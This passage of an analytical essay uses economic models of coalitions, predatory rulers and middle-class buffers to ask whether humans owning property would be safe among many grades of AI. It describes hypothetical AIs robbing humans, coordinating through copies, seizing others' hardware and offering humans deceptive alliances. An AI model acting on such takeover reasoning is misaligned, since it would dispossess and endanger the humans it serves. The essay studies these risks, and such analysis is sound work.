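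Assadi's argument also assumes that AIs keep becoming obsolete after humans have. Filan found this plausible but could imagine AI improvement eventually stopping. Assadi suggested that changing tastes might then make AIs obsolete, because the AIs best at making one children's fad may not be the best at making the next. He also wondered whether AIs might want to retire. Filan replied that anyone who builds an AI to do work would prefer it not to want that, and Assadi didn't insist.

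Humans are already in something like the A machines' position, since many expect AIs to overtake them. Filan asked why this doesn't stop humans from killing pigs. Assadi answered that most people have never thought of their conduct as an example to future AIs, and that animals take no part in any system of mutual restraint. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are vegetarian more often than other people, but that most of them still eat meat. Concern for animals could explain the difference as well as fear of being overtaken could. Even among people who think about being overtaken for a living, the fear has little effect on whether they eat meat.

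### How much fear is enough

Adding time to the earlier example of an A machine that owns 100 shows more exactly what the fear has to outweigh. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine's share of the humans' property would be 2. Joining the robbery raises the chance that it will lose everything in the next period, and it counts a loss in the next period at 0.9 of its size. It refuses to join if:

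0.9 × extra chance of losing everything × 100 > 2

The extra chance must therefore exceed about 2.2 percent, or 1 in 45. This looks like an easy condition to meet, but only because the loot is so small. A share of 2 is roughly what the machine would get if humans owned 2 percent of all wealth and the machines divided it in proportion to what they already had. The temptation grows quickly if humans own more:

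| Humans' share of all wealth | Loot for a machine that owns 100 | Extra chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6% |
| 10% | 11 | 12% |
| 25% | 33 | 37% |
| 50% | 100 | More than 100%, so nothing deters it |

Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than humans and invest it. But humans start out owning nearly everything. In the early years, AIs would have little to lose and much to gain, so humans would have to rely on AIs being too weak to win. The situation becomes dangerous if AIs become strong enough to win before they own much, which is a reason to start paying them early. Salib and Goldstein also think it is better to grant AIs rights too early than too late, partly because an early grant requires humans to give something up and so shows that they mean to cooperate.

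Delay weakens the fear too. With the same discount, a loss 38 periods away counts for less than 2 percent of its size, so even a machine that was certain to lose its 100 then would take the 2 today. Machines that quickly go out of date therefore have more reason to protect humans than machines that stay current for longer. This is awkward for Assadi, because the slow takeoff he prefers would postpone the loss that the A machines are supposed to fear.

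The extra chance must also depend on what the machine itself does. If a million A machines decide separately, one refusal will almost never stop the robbery, and the machine that refuses loses its share. Someone who gives up bacon to set an example for future AIs has the same problem. The fear can restrain A machines if they decide as a group, or if they are copies that reason alike, so that when one refuses, they all do. Copies could therefore help prevent the robbery, although they also make Grace's plots easier to organise.

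Fear can also come too late. Assadi imagines AIs reasoning as in Martin Niemöller's poem, "first they came for the humans." Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, at first supported Hitler and became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He concluded that people who want to be safe should not violate the rights of others, but by then the first victims had already lost theirs. If the A machines learn the same way, they will learn only after the humans have lost their rights.

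### When one grade knows it is the last

If everyone knows that nothing will ever overtake C, the C machines have nobody to fear, and they take the A and B machines' property once those machines are obsolete. The B machines can foresee this. Since C will rob them whether or not they spare the weak, they may as well rob the A machines and the humans while they can. The A machines reason the same way about B and rob the humans first. The extra chance in the inequality has fallen to zero, because each grade below C is certain to be robbed whatever it does.

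Salib sees the same danger between humans and AIs. He told Filan that if both sides can predict a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile, they will expect a war on that date and start it now. An end 2 million years away would probably not matter. Peace in his model with Goldstein also depends on the game having no fixed number of rounds.

Machines may refrain from robbing weaker ones if they are unsure whether a stronger grade will follow. Suppose the C machines see a 5 percent chance that a D grade will appear, and believe D would be 50 percentage points more likely to rob them if they had robbed those below. Robbing then raises their chance of losing everything by 2.5 percentage points, just above the 2.2 points needed to deter them. So they may hold back even if they are 95 percent sure of being the last grade. If the loot were 20 instead of 2, they would hold back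 only if they thought D was at least 45 percent likely to appear.

D also needs a reason to care about what C did, and it has one if every grade follows the same rule of sparing everyone below it except those who robbed someone weaker. C then keeps its property by sparing B, and D follows the rule because an E grade may one day judge D. This rule is close to the one Vinge credited to Good, and it supplies the payoff that Vinge said was hard to articulate.

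Machines could also settle on a worse outcome, in which each grade robs the one before it. If every grade expects the next to rob it regardless of its record, robbing is the sensible choice for all of them, however uncertain the end of the sequence is. So uncertainty makes restraint possible, but the machines also need a reason to expect restraint from their successors. A long history of trading and owning property under one law might provide that reason. This is the best argument for the slow takeoff that Assadi wants, even though a slow takeoff postpones obsolescence.

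### A strike by the weaker machines

Filan then gave Assadi a harder case, in which the top grade of AIs will never be obsolete and does 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. Assadi accepted that nobody would rob the top grade. But he said that if it robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might respond with a sort of general strike, and the extra cost of labour could outweigh the gains from the robbery.

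The weaker AIs could cancel the gain from expropriation by raising their prices, without stopping work. Suppose the top grade buys their work for 40 a year, and taking the humans' property would bring it 10 a year. A 25 percent price rise would cancel that gain. The weaker AIs wouldn't need to coordinate, because any AI that expected to keep less of its pay might ask for more. But frightened AIs might instead work for less in return for protection, and the top grade would then gain cheaper labour as well as the humans' property.

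Filan countered that the most capable AIs could get rid of the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' hardware. Human conquerors cannot do this. Assadi remarked that if America conquered Alaska, it could not produce an Alaskan Guive and an Alaskan Daniel. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, partly because AIs that can easily coordinate with many copies of themselves may no longer have a reason to keep the peace.

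Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land. If the weaker AIs lived in a data centre and knew that they were about to be robbed, they could blow it up and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that as computers became more valuable, their owners would protect them better. Assadi doubted this, because people have probably spent less effort securing each computer as computers have become cheaper.

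Even successful sabotage might not deter the top grade. Suppose the top grade earns 60, the weaker AIs earn 40, and the top grade could earn another 60 by running copies of itself on their hardware. If the weaker AIs destroy half of that hardware, the top grade ends up with 90. If they destroy all of it, the top grade still has its original 60. To make it poorer than before, they would have to damage its own machines or withhold work that it can't do without. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could make this sort of threat, using an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips. Losing those chips would hurt AIs more than humans.

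The top grade may still need smaller AIs. Assadi argued that nobody would build a gigantic brain for a simple, repetitive task, so if the top grade wiped out the small AIs, it would have to make new ones. Filan agreed. But the new ones would start without property, and the top grade could try to build them without a desire for it. So even if small AIs were indispensable as workers, that might not protect anyone's savings.

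### A single theft and a single machine

A robbery might also begin without a plan. Filan worried that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating someone to some degree, and that after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft is 39 percent among 100 AIs and 92 percent among 500. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

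In Grace's account, large numbers protect the weak because plotters need many recruits, but a chain reaction needs only one thief. If no agent has much power, the others can make a thief return what it took, and the next one will hesitate. If the thief is among the strongest, agents of similar strength may find it easier to tolerate the theft or copy it. A population with many levels of capability would therefore need strong agents willing to act against their equals on behalf of much weaker ones.

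Assadi acknowledges that the argument fails against a single AI that can do everything it needs by itself, because such an AI has no partners to frighten. He told Filan that a well-coordinated society of AIs would be just as dangerous if it quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy. He considers one AI that pulls ahead slowly, or twenty that pull ahead quickly together, less dangerous than one that pulls ahead quickly alone, but he doesn't know which of the first two is worse. Against a sudden takeoff he looks to other remedies, such as punitive damages for companies that almost cause one.

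Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if the world follows his advice, and at perhaps twice that if it doesn't. He also sees a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI software will improve itself in a runaway loop. If most such loops ended in disaster, they would account for nearly all of the risk that remains even if the world follows his advice, and a world of many property-owning AIs would add almost none. Such a low risk is hard to reconcile with the early years, when humans would still own most things and the AIs' fear of being next would be weakest. Assadi is less optimistic about smaller losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them, and he accepts that taking part of what a weaker group owns can be economically rational.

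## Two formal models: coalitions that expel members and predators that compete

Assadi's machines have to work out whom the strong will rob next, after the humans. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin solved an exact version of this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), which is about juntas and similar regimes. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else. The winners share the prize in proportion to their power, and the losers get nothing. The same thing can then happen among the winners, because nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally.

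Each agent therefore wants to belong to a self-enforcing coalition, a group in power in which no stable subgroup is strong enough to throw out the rest. The exact definition is recursive:

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing coalition with more than half of its power.

The definition builds up from the smallest coalitions, so it isn't circular. A single agent is always self-enforcing because it contains no smaller coalition. From this we can determine which pairs are self-enforcing, then which groups of three, and so on.

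Under a second condition, the ruling coalition is the one with the least total power among the self-enforcing coalitions that hold more than half of all the power. The whole population may be one of these coalitions. Any two of them have at least one member in common, who prefers the weaker one because it gives its members larger shares.

### Who expels whom

Suppose there are two agents, named after their powers, 3 and 5. Agent 5 has more than half of the total power, so it expels agent 3.

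Adding an agent 4 between them saves agent 3. Any two of the three now have a majority, so agents 3 and 4 could expel agent 5. But agent 4 would then outweigh agent 3 and expel it, so agent 3 refuses to take part. In every other pair, the stronger member would likewise expel the weaker. Because no pair is self-enforcing, the group of three is, and everyone survives, with agent 3 getting a quarter of the prize.

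In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, farsighted agents carry out at most one round of expulsions, and three agents as close in power as these never expel anyone. In another paper, they recount the contrary view of the economist Gordon Tullock, who thought that plots would gradually reduce a junta to one man.

The general condition for three agents is simple. Call their powers a, b and c, from weakest to strongest. No pair is ever self-enforcing, so the only danger is that the strongest can win alone, which it can if c is greater than a + b. All three survive if:

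a > c − b

The weakest of three agents is safe if its power exceeds the gap between the other two. This is the same as requiring that the strongest does not outweigh the other two combined.

Under this condition, an intermediate agent protects the weakest agent only if it is nearly as strong as the strongest. With only agents 1 and 9, agent 9 expels agent 1. If agent 5 joins them, exactly halfway between, agent 9 outweighs the other two combined and expels both. If agent 8.5 joins instead, the gap between the two strongest agents is only 0.5, and all three survive.

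With four agents, the intermediate ones may not need the weakest. For example, agents with powers of 1, 4, 6 and 8 are evenly spaced from 4 upwards. Agents 4, 6 and 8 form a self-enforcing coalition, because the gap between 6 and 8 is smaller than 4. Agent 1 can't form one with any two of the others, because their powers differ by at least 2, which is more than agent 1's power. So agents 4, 6 and 8 expel agent 1.

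This is close to what the predatory answer describes, but the model leaves out the kind of precedent Grace and Assadi rely on. An expulsion changes who is left without making the survivors any more willing to rob each other. Agent 4 is the weakest of the three that remain, but it is in no danger of being expelled next, because that group of three was safe for it before the expulsion and still is.

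The result changes if the three stronger agents are closer together. With powers of 1, 4, 4.5 and 4.9, no two of the stronger agents differ by as much as 1, so agent 1 can form a self-enforcing coalition with any two of them. The coalition with the least total power, agents 1, 4 and 4.5, has 9.5 out of 14.4 and expels agent 4.9, the strongest. Agent 4 gets 42 percent of the prize in this coalition but would get only 30 percent if it ruled with agents 4.5 and 4.9, because agent 1 takes a much smaller share than agent 4.9 would.

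A related disadvantage of strength has appeared in laboratory experiments. In *Too Big to Prevail*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, players form a coalition and may then reopen the division of the prize. Under these rules, a player can suffer from being too strong, presumably because the others expect it to demand more once it joins.

Agent 1 is safe because it can tip the balance between stronger agents. It can do this where the gaps between them are smaller than its own power, as they are with powers of 4, 4.5 and 4.9 but not with 4, 6 and 8. The relevant gap can also be between one agent and a group. With powers of 3, 6 and 10, agent 10 outweighs the other two combined and expels them. If an agent with power 2 arrives, the three weaker agents have a combined power of 11, and everyone survives. Agent 2's power is smaller than the gap between 3 and 6 and the gap between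 6 and 10, but agents 3 and 6 need it to hold off agent 10.

Requiring more than a simple majority for an expulsion does not always help the weak. The 2008 paper allows for higher thresholds, and a two-thirds rule would save agent 3 when it is alone with agent 5, which has only 62.5 percent of their combined power. But if agent 4 is also present, agents 4 and 5 together hold 75 percent, enough to expel agent 3. Agent 5 would then have 56 percent of the remaining power, too little to expel agent 4. Agents 4 and 5 can therefore trust each other, so they expel agent 3, which would have been safe under a simple majority.

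### One more agent

Under majority rule, adding or removing a single agent always breaks a self-enforcing coalition. If two self-enforcing coalitions with no members in common merge, the one with more than half of the combined power expels the other, unless they are exactly equal. A newcomer counts as a self-enforcing coalition of one, so either the old members expel it or it expels them. For example, agents with power 3, 4 and 5 would expel an agent with power 10, but an agent with power 13 would expel all three. Removing a member also breaks the coalition. If the remaining group were self-enforcing, adding the member back would break it, so the original coalition could not have been self-enforcing.

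This result makes it hard to say anything general about smooth populations. Suppose that the weakest agent has a power of 1 and each grade is 1.5 times as strong as the one below, as in the earlier example of eleven grades. The model gives these results for the first few populations:

| Number of grades | Power of the strongest | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | The strongest |
| 3 | 2.25 | Everyone |
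| 4 | 3.4 | All but the strongest |
| 5 | 5.1 | Grades 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 7.6 | Grades 3, 4 and 5 |

All these populations are equally smooth, yet the weakest agent loses in three of them and survives in two. With four or more grades, the strongest agent loses too, and the agents just below it do best. Neither the protective nor the predatory answer predicts this result. In the population with five grades, both the strongest and the weakest agents lose.

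In the model, when powers are nearly equal and the majority rules, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on can be self-enforcing, where each size is one more than twice the previous one. A group of four, five or six breaks up because some three of its members have a majority and can trust each other. A group of seven stays together because no three of its members have a majority, and any four, five or six who expelled the rest would go on to break up themselves.

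Of a hundred agents with nearly equal power, 63 would therefore rule, since a group of 31 is too small to win. They would be the weakest 63, because the winning coalition with the least power rules, and they would expel the 37 strongest. In the earlier example based on Grace's argument, by contrast, a hundred agents with equal power left each other alone because too few of them could be sure they wouldn't be victims.

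This is little comfort to the weak, because "nearly equal" is a strict requirement. A group of seven holds together only if its four weakest members have more combined power than its three strongest, so each member can have at most about 8 percent more power than the one ranked just below. For a group of 63, the limit is about 0.1 percent, so the strongest member can have only about 6 percent more power than the weakest. A population of humans and superhuman machines could meet that condition only if power barely depended on ability.

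The agents must also know each other's powers exactly. This is plausible in a group of three. In a group of a hundred, agents 63 and 64 are almost indistinguishable, but one of them rules and the other loses everything. If neither knows which it would be, both may refuse to take part, as Grace expects. The model is therefore a fair test of whether the weak can tip the balance among a few powerful agents, but it assumes away the difficulty of choosing a dividing line in a large population.

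The assumption that power stays fixed is another simplification. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, finds that a self-enforcing coalition may fail if winners gain power from what they win. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, if agent 5's power grows to 7.1 while the others' power stays the same, agent 5 can expel both of them. Agent 3 could foresee this and still have no good option, because helping agent 4 to expel agent 5 early would leave agent 3 alone with the stronger agent 4.

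### What students did with the same powers

In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) had 132 students at the University of Hawaii play a version of the game for money. In each round, the software gave three players powers of 20, 35 and 45 and picked one of them to propose a coalition. The other players named in the proposal voted on it. If it passed, anyone left out was eliminated, and the remaining players could propose again. The pot was usually 5 dollars.

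In theory, all three players should always survive, because the gap between 35 and 45 is smaller than 20. But all three survived in only about 30 percent of the early games. One player ended up with the whole pot in at least half of the first few games.

The middle player, with a power of 35, caused much of the trouble by proposing an alliance with the weakest player 73 percent of the time. This alliance could expel the strongest player, but it left the weakest with no protection from its partner, who could then take everything. The weakest player, with a power of 20, accepted two-player alliances about half the time, so proposing this alliance earned the middle player an average of 2.84 dollars, compared with 1.80 for proposing that all three share.

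Players became more careful with practice, but even from the ninth game onwards, the share of games in which all three survived increased to only about 40 percent. The share seemed higher still when the pot was 50 dollars, though there were too few sessions with that pot to be certain.

The weakest player is protected by its own refusal to join, so its safety depends on its foresight. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humans won't be able to tell whether a machine's proposal is honest or a swindle. If they are right, humans would do worse in this game than the students did, even with enough power to tip the balance. An A machine that offered humans an alliance against C would be making the same offer as the player with a power of 35.

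### A predator that leaves something behind

An agent that outweighs all the others combined expels them, and the model does not describe what happens to them afterward. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses an even simpler model, without coalitions. It adapts a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from any weaker one, to a population of humans whose strength varies continuously from 0 to 1, plus a single AI. Even this continuous range protects nobody. If the AI is the strongest agent, the others keep something only if it wants less than the total available.

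Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks whether a predator that could take everything would want to. His superintelligence cares nothing for human welfare and wants the zinc that humans have, for example to make paperclips. Gans suggests that such a machine might hold back for fear of losing control of the AIs it sent out to gather resources. Thompson considers the harder case of a machine strong enough to control them. He begins with humans in a strong position and then weakens that position step by step.

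In the first step, humans can still punish theft, and they do so if they would lose more from the theft than from punishing it. If they would lose 50 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, the machine expects punishment and trades instead. If they would lose 80 from punishing it, the machine steals. Even in this rather favourable case, the machine can steal small amounts, because humans would not give up 20 to recover 5.

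In the second step, the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals live nearby and humans can move to them. The machine may steal everything, after which humans leave with what remains of their capacity to produce. Or it may "skim", which means taking little enough that they stay. Call its income S from stealing everything once, s in each later period after humans have left, and T in each period from skimming. If it values income in the next period at a fraction δ of income today, it skims when:

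δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the future income the machine loses by stealing, and the right side is the extra it gains today. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the machine skims as long as it values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which predators compete for victims by taking less.

In the third step, the machine has no rivals and humans have nowhere else to go. It now chooses between stealing everything and taxing, and the same inequality applies. This time, stealing reduces its later income because people who have lost everything produce less. Thompson argues that a machine with backups and no natural lifespan would be very patient, so it would tax. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more.

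Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit collects more over time by taking only part of what people produce and protecting the rest from other thieves. The main example in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Most people in his territory apparently preferred his heavy taxes to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

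The rancher still takes as much as he can. Olson's ruler raises taxes until raising them further would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. The Habsburg kings of Spain were collecting all they could, as were the Bourbon kings of France on the eve of the Revolution. So even when this protection works, it permits severe partial expropriation. Olson expects a democratic majority to take less, because its members also earn market income and lose some of it when taxes discourage work.

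Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), doubts that the stationary bandit is so much better than the roving one. Stalin and Mao were stationary, but they did not behave like owners trying to maximise their profits. Thompson avoids this objection only by assuming that the machine would behave that way. A machine built to maximise paperclips might calculate more consistently than a dictator, but one that wanted humans out of the way for other reasons would not be deterred by lower tax receipts.

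### Many thieves, and thieves in a hurry

For Olson, competing thieves are the worst case, while Thompson's humans do better with rivals nearby than with a single master. The results differ because Olson's roving bandits prey on the same people, whereas each of Thompson's machines has a monopoly on theft in its own area. If a roving bandit takes only 40 from a village that has 100, he leaves 60 for the next bandit and gains nothing from his restraint.

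Intermediate agents could easily produce Olson's version. If A, B and C machines can all rob the same humans, each has less reason to spare them than C would have if only C could rob them. A patient C machine might then protect the humans from A and B to tax them itself, as Feng did with his subjects. An A or B machine could offer Thompson's kind of refuge only if it were strong enough to keep C out of its own territory. As in the coalition model, humans benefit more from near-equals at the top than from a smooth range of capabilities below them.

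A ruler also needs to expect a long reign. Olson points out that an autocrat gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time he expects to remain in power. If a farm is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax, he gains by seizing it unless he expects to rule for at least 20 years.

Machines that quickly go out of date would be in a similar hurry. This conflicts with Assadi's hope that machines which expect to be overtaken will respect property because they fear losing their own next. A C machine that expects a D grade in three years can collect only 15 in tax from the farm, so seizing it looks better if C can get the farm's full value of 100. To do that, C must either use up the farm's value within three years or keep the farm once D arrives. Land is hard to use up so quickly, and D may follow C's example and seize the farm. C has more reason to seize stocks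 of fuel or chips, because it can consume them before D arrives.

### Trade on credit and the worst case

Thompson's last step removes the long-term stake. The machine has one chance to rob humans and will not meet them again. If they produce a large stock of zinc, it will take all of it. So they produce only what they need to live on, which makes them hardly worth robbing. To get more zinc, the machine has to pay them before they produce it.

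It pays in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Suppose the zinc is worth 100 to it after subtracting the price, and ignoring humans and doing something else would bring in 60. It then pays in advance if it values income at delivery at 60 percent or more of income today. Otherwise it leaves humans alone with very little.

Thompson adapted this model from an earlier economic study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. The result depends on when the game ends. Once humans have made the zinc, the machine could take it along with the advance payment, but Thompson's game stops when they deliver. The machine also can't force people to work. He treats slavery separately, arguing that a patient owner would feed and educate slaves if that raised their output. He presents this as an outcome with a limit on cruelty, not as a good one.

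Thompson concludes from the four steps that the worst outcome, in which the machine takes everything, requires three conditions at once: humans can't impose credible punishments, they have nowhere else to go, and the machine is short-sighted.

### When humans produce nothing

The third condition does not work as Thompson describes if the machine can use human property without humans. In his model, stealing everything is costly because later income falls. The table keeps the earlier figures, with 100 from stealing everything once and 40 a period from taxing, and varies the income that follows the theft:

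| Income in each period after taking everything | How much the machine must value the next period, compared with this one, to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 35 | 92% |
| 39 | 98% |
| 40 or more | No amount is enough |

Once the machine earns as much after the theft as it would from taxing, it steals however patient it is. If it earns more, patience makes theft more attractive, because a patient machine gives more weight to the extra income it will earn later. The worst outcome therefore does not require all three of Thompson's conditions, since even a perfectly far-sighted machine can take everything.

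The rentiers of 2100 are in this position, because a change of owner need not reduce what the machines produce. A machine that takes a farm from an idle human collects all the rent instead of part of it.

Olson's limit on taxes disappears for the same reason. If people work less as taxes rise, so that a tax rate of t leaves a fraction 1 − t of the original output, the ruler collects t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50 percent. But land doesn't shrink when its owner pays more tax. If output stays the same, the ruler collects t, which is highest at 100 percent. The ruler can therefore raise the tax on idle landowners until it takes everything, without losing revenue at any point.

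Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, cites comparative advantage as a reason to expect humans to keep producing. But his protections for humans who can neither impose sanctions nor leave then last only as long as their work is worth more than the resources they use.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient machine and thinks it would have little reason to steal. But such a machine could still want human land. If it only pollutes, he suggests that humans might pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the damage were greater. They would need property to pay with, and the machine would need a reason to accept payment instead of taking the property.

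Olson draws a more optimistic conclusion about people who can't produce a surplus. Hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, he writes, because captives could not produce enough to be worth guarding. Although low output protected hunter-gatherers from slavery, it would not have stopped someone who wanted their land from taking their hunting grounds.

Being able to leave protects rentiers less than it protects workers. A worker who has lost everything can still take her skills to a rival, which deprives the thief of her future output. A rentier has to move his property before it is stolen, which is possible for some financial assets but not for land. The threat to leave can still deter theft if other owners respond to one theft by moving their remaining property to a rival machine.

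Punishment depends less on human labour than Thompson's other protections do, and intermediate agents might provide it. If a theft by C would cost humans 50 and punishing it would cost the A and B machines 20, humans could pay them 30 to punish it and still be better off. But machines strong enough to stop C may also be strong enough to take the whole 50 themselves. Under the coalition model, humans could trust A and B only if they were so closely matched with C that both sides needed the little power humans had.

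## The middle class as a buffer: Britain from enclosure to 1848

Aristotle also looked for safety in a group that could tip the balance, but he thought this group was the middle class. In Book IV of the *Politics*, he divides the citizens of a state into the very rich, the very poor and those with moderate property. He thought the very rich never learn to obey and the very poor don't know how to command, so a city made up only of these two becomes one of masters and slaves, in which the rich despise the poor and the poor envy the rich. He argued that people in the middle don't covet their neighbours' goods and that others have little desire for theirs.

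Aristotle wanted the middle class to be stronger than the rich and the poor together, or at least stronger than either alone. But a weaker middle class can still stop the rich by joining the poor if it has more power than the gap between them, as in the model of coalitions that expel members. If the rich have a power of 50 and the poor 30, a middle class of 25 is enough, but one of 10 is not. Aristotle's evidence is thin. He says that large states, where the middle class is bigger, suffer less from faction, and that Solon and other great lawgivers had moderate wealth.

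This middle class protected citizens from each other, but the smooth range of wealth among them did not protect the slaves who worked in the city's houses and fields. Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature, and he did not count slaves in any of his three classes.

### The tax that a middle class would choose

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) presents a formal model with the same three classes. The rich hold power at first, and the poor, who are the largest group, may revolt. The rich can respond by using force, promising to share their income, or giving other people the vote. A promise is weak because the rich can withdraw it once the threat of revolt has passed. Voters can defend what they have won, but the rich will accept democracy only if they would lose less by it than by using force.

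In the model, the cost of democracy is a tax. Everyone pays the same rate on income, everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds, and higher rates waste more. If a rate of τ wastes a fraction C(τ) of average income, someone with income y in a country with average income ȳ prefers the rate at which:

C′(τ) = 1 − y/ȳ

The left side is the extra waste from a slightly higher rate. If the waste is τ²/2, the left side is τ, so the preferred rate is the percentage by which a person's income falls short of the average. Someone with 80 percent of average income wants a 20 percent tax, and anyone above the average wants none.

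The example population has 45 poor, 40 middle-class and 15 rich people. No class has a majority, so the deciding voter is middle-class. The average income is 100, and each poor person earns 40. The table varies the income of the middle class, and the rich earn the rest.

| Middle-class income | Tax that voters choose | Share of their income the rich would lose in a democracy | Income of a poor person after tax |
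|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 32% | 56 |
| 80 | 20% | 15% | 50 |
| 95 | 5% | 3% | 43 |

The rich prefer force whenever it would cost them less than democracy. If force would destroy 20 percent of their income, they use it in the first row and accept democracy in the other two. Acemoglu and Robinson call the middle class a buffer because, when it is large and affluent, it keeps taxes low enough for the rich to put up with elections.

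They say only that it "may" do so, because the poor have to accept the result too. Suppose a revolution would destroy 78 percent of all income and leave the rest to the poor, who would get 49 each. The poor accept democracy in the first two rows, where they end up with 56 or 50, but not in the third, where they get 43. When the middle class is too well off, it offers the poor too little to prevent a revolution, and the rich, knowing this, go back to using force.

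Acemoglu and Robinson's *Our Argument* (2006) illustrates the theory with five Latin American countries. Costa Rica and Colombia, which had many small coffee growers, became fairly stable though restricted democracies. Guatemala, El Salvador and Nicaragua had few such growers and suffered coups and repression. Five countries are a small sample, and Colombia held elections through decades of civil war, so the buffer did not keep the rural poor safe even there.

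The middle class can also share power with the rich from the start. Say there are 60 poor people who earn 50, 30 middle-class people who earn 90 and 10 rich people who earn 430. The poor are now a majority and would set a tax of 50 percent, which would cost a rich person 41 percent of her income and a middle-class person only 8 percent. If a crackdown would destroy 20 percent of everyone's income, only the rich want it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why dictatorships under pressure often split into hardliners and softliners. But the softliners don't necessarily win. If the two groups choose whatever maximizes their combined income, they order any crackdown that destroys less than 29 percent of everyone's income, because the rich have so much more money at stake.

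A middle-class person who may become poor has another reason to oppose the crackdown. Under an elite that levies no tax, she has 90 if she stays middle class and 50 if she becomes poor. In a democracy, she has 82.5 if she stays middle class and 62.5 if she becomes poor. She therefore prefers democracy if her chance of becoming poor is above 37.5 percent. Assadi's A machines are in the same position because they expect newer models to overtake them. Their chance of being overtaken may be close to 100 percent, though it may not happen for a long time.

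### A bribe for one, a robbery for the other

Nobody in the three-class model can expropriate one group and pay off another, because everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same share of the revenue. Acemoglu and Robinson say that payments to particular groups would not change their main results about how countries become democratic, but such payments matter a great deal for who gets expropriated.

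Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects limits only when it is in his interest, usually because citizens would react together if he overstepped. Citizens have different interests, so they struggle to agree on when to react, and a ruler can make agreement harder by robbing some of them and sharing the loot with others.

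In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, the economists Cason and Mui (2012) had real players play a game based on Weingast's model. A leader can rob one of two subjects. The victim loses 6, half of which is destroyed, and the leader gives 1 of the remaining 3 to the other subject as a bribe. The robbery fails only if both subjects pay the cost of challenging it. The bribed subject would lose money by challenging, so she stays quiet, and the victim, who cannot win alone, gives in.

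Repeating the game should give a bribed subject a reason to object, since she may be the next victim. But it also lets the leader retaliate by robbing her in the next round and bribing the first victim instead. Leaders in the experiment did retaliate against beneficiaries who had challenged them, and even in the repeated games they chose to rob one subject and bribe the other at least half the time. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often in a version where the software reshuffled the subjects' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had objected.

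So the fear of being robbed next can help the robber. Assadi and Grace assume that an A machine endangers itself by helping to rob the humans. But if the C machines punish anyone who objects, an A machine endangers itself sooner by refusing to help. The reshuffled labels suggest a remedy, which is to let agents object anonymously, as voters do in a secret ballot.

Letting the two subjects send each other private messages also helped, and the important message was the beneficiary's statement that she intended to challenge. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) later found that letting subjects write freely, instead of sending more restricted messages, raised the rate of successful joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015)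 found that replacing each player with a group did not change how often leaders robbed or subjects resisted. The two subjects in these games are equally strong, so the results concern people who take bribes, whatever their rank.

Aristotle's middle class keeps the rich and the poor from plundering each other. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the middle class mainly protects the rich from high taxes, and it protects the poor from soldiers only because the rich no longer need to send any. Weingast's united citizens protect whomever the ruler targets. The humans of 2100 would not quite fit any of these roles. They would own a great deal, like the rich in the model, but would have no army to use in bargaining over the terms of a new order. They would be weak, like the poor, but too weak to threaten a revolution.

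Human owners could still benefit from the vote on taxes. If machines with nearly average wealth set a single tax rate for humans and machines, they would choose a low one. This relies on the shared law that Grace and Hanson want. A machine majority that could tax humans separately would have no reason to keep the rate on humans low.

### How Parliament enclosed a parish

Eighteenth-century England is a good place to test whether a smooth range of ranks protects the weakest from expropriation by statute. Dukes, squires, tenant farmers, smallholders, shopkeepers, cottagers and labourers shaded into each other, and all of them lived under one law and could in principle go to the same courts. Parliament still passed thousands of acts that let landowners take the commons from the villagers, which should have been hard if the range of ranks protected the weakest.

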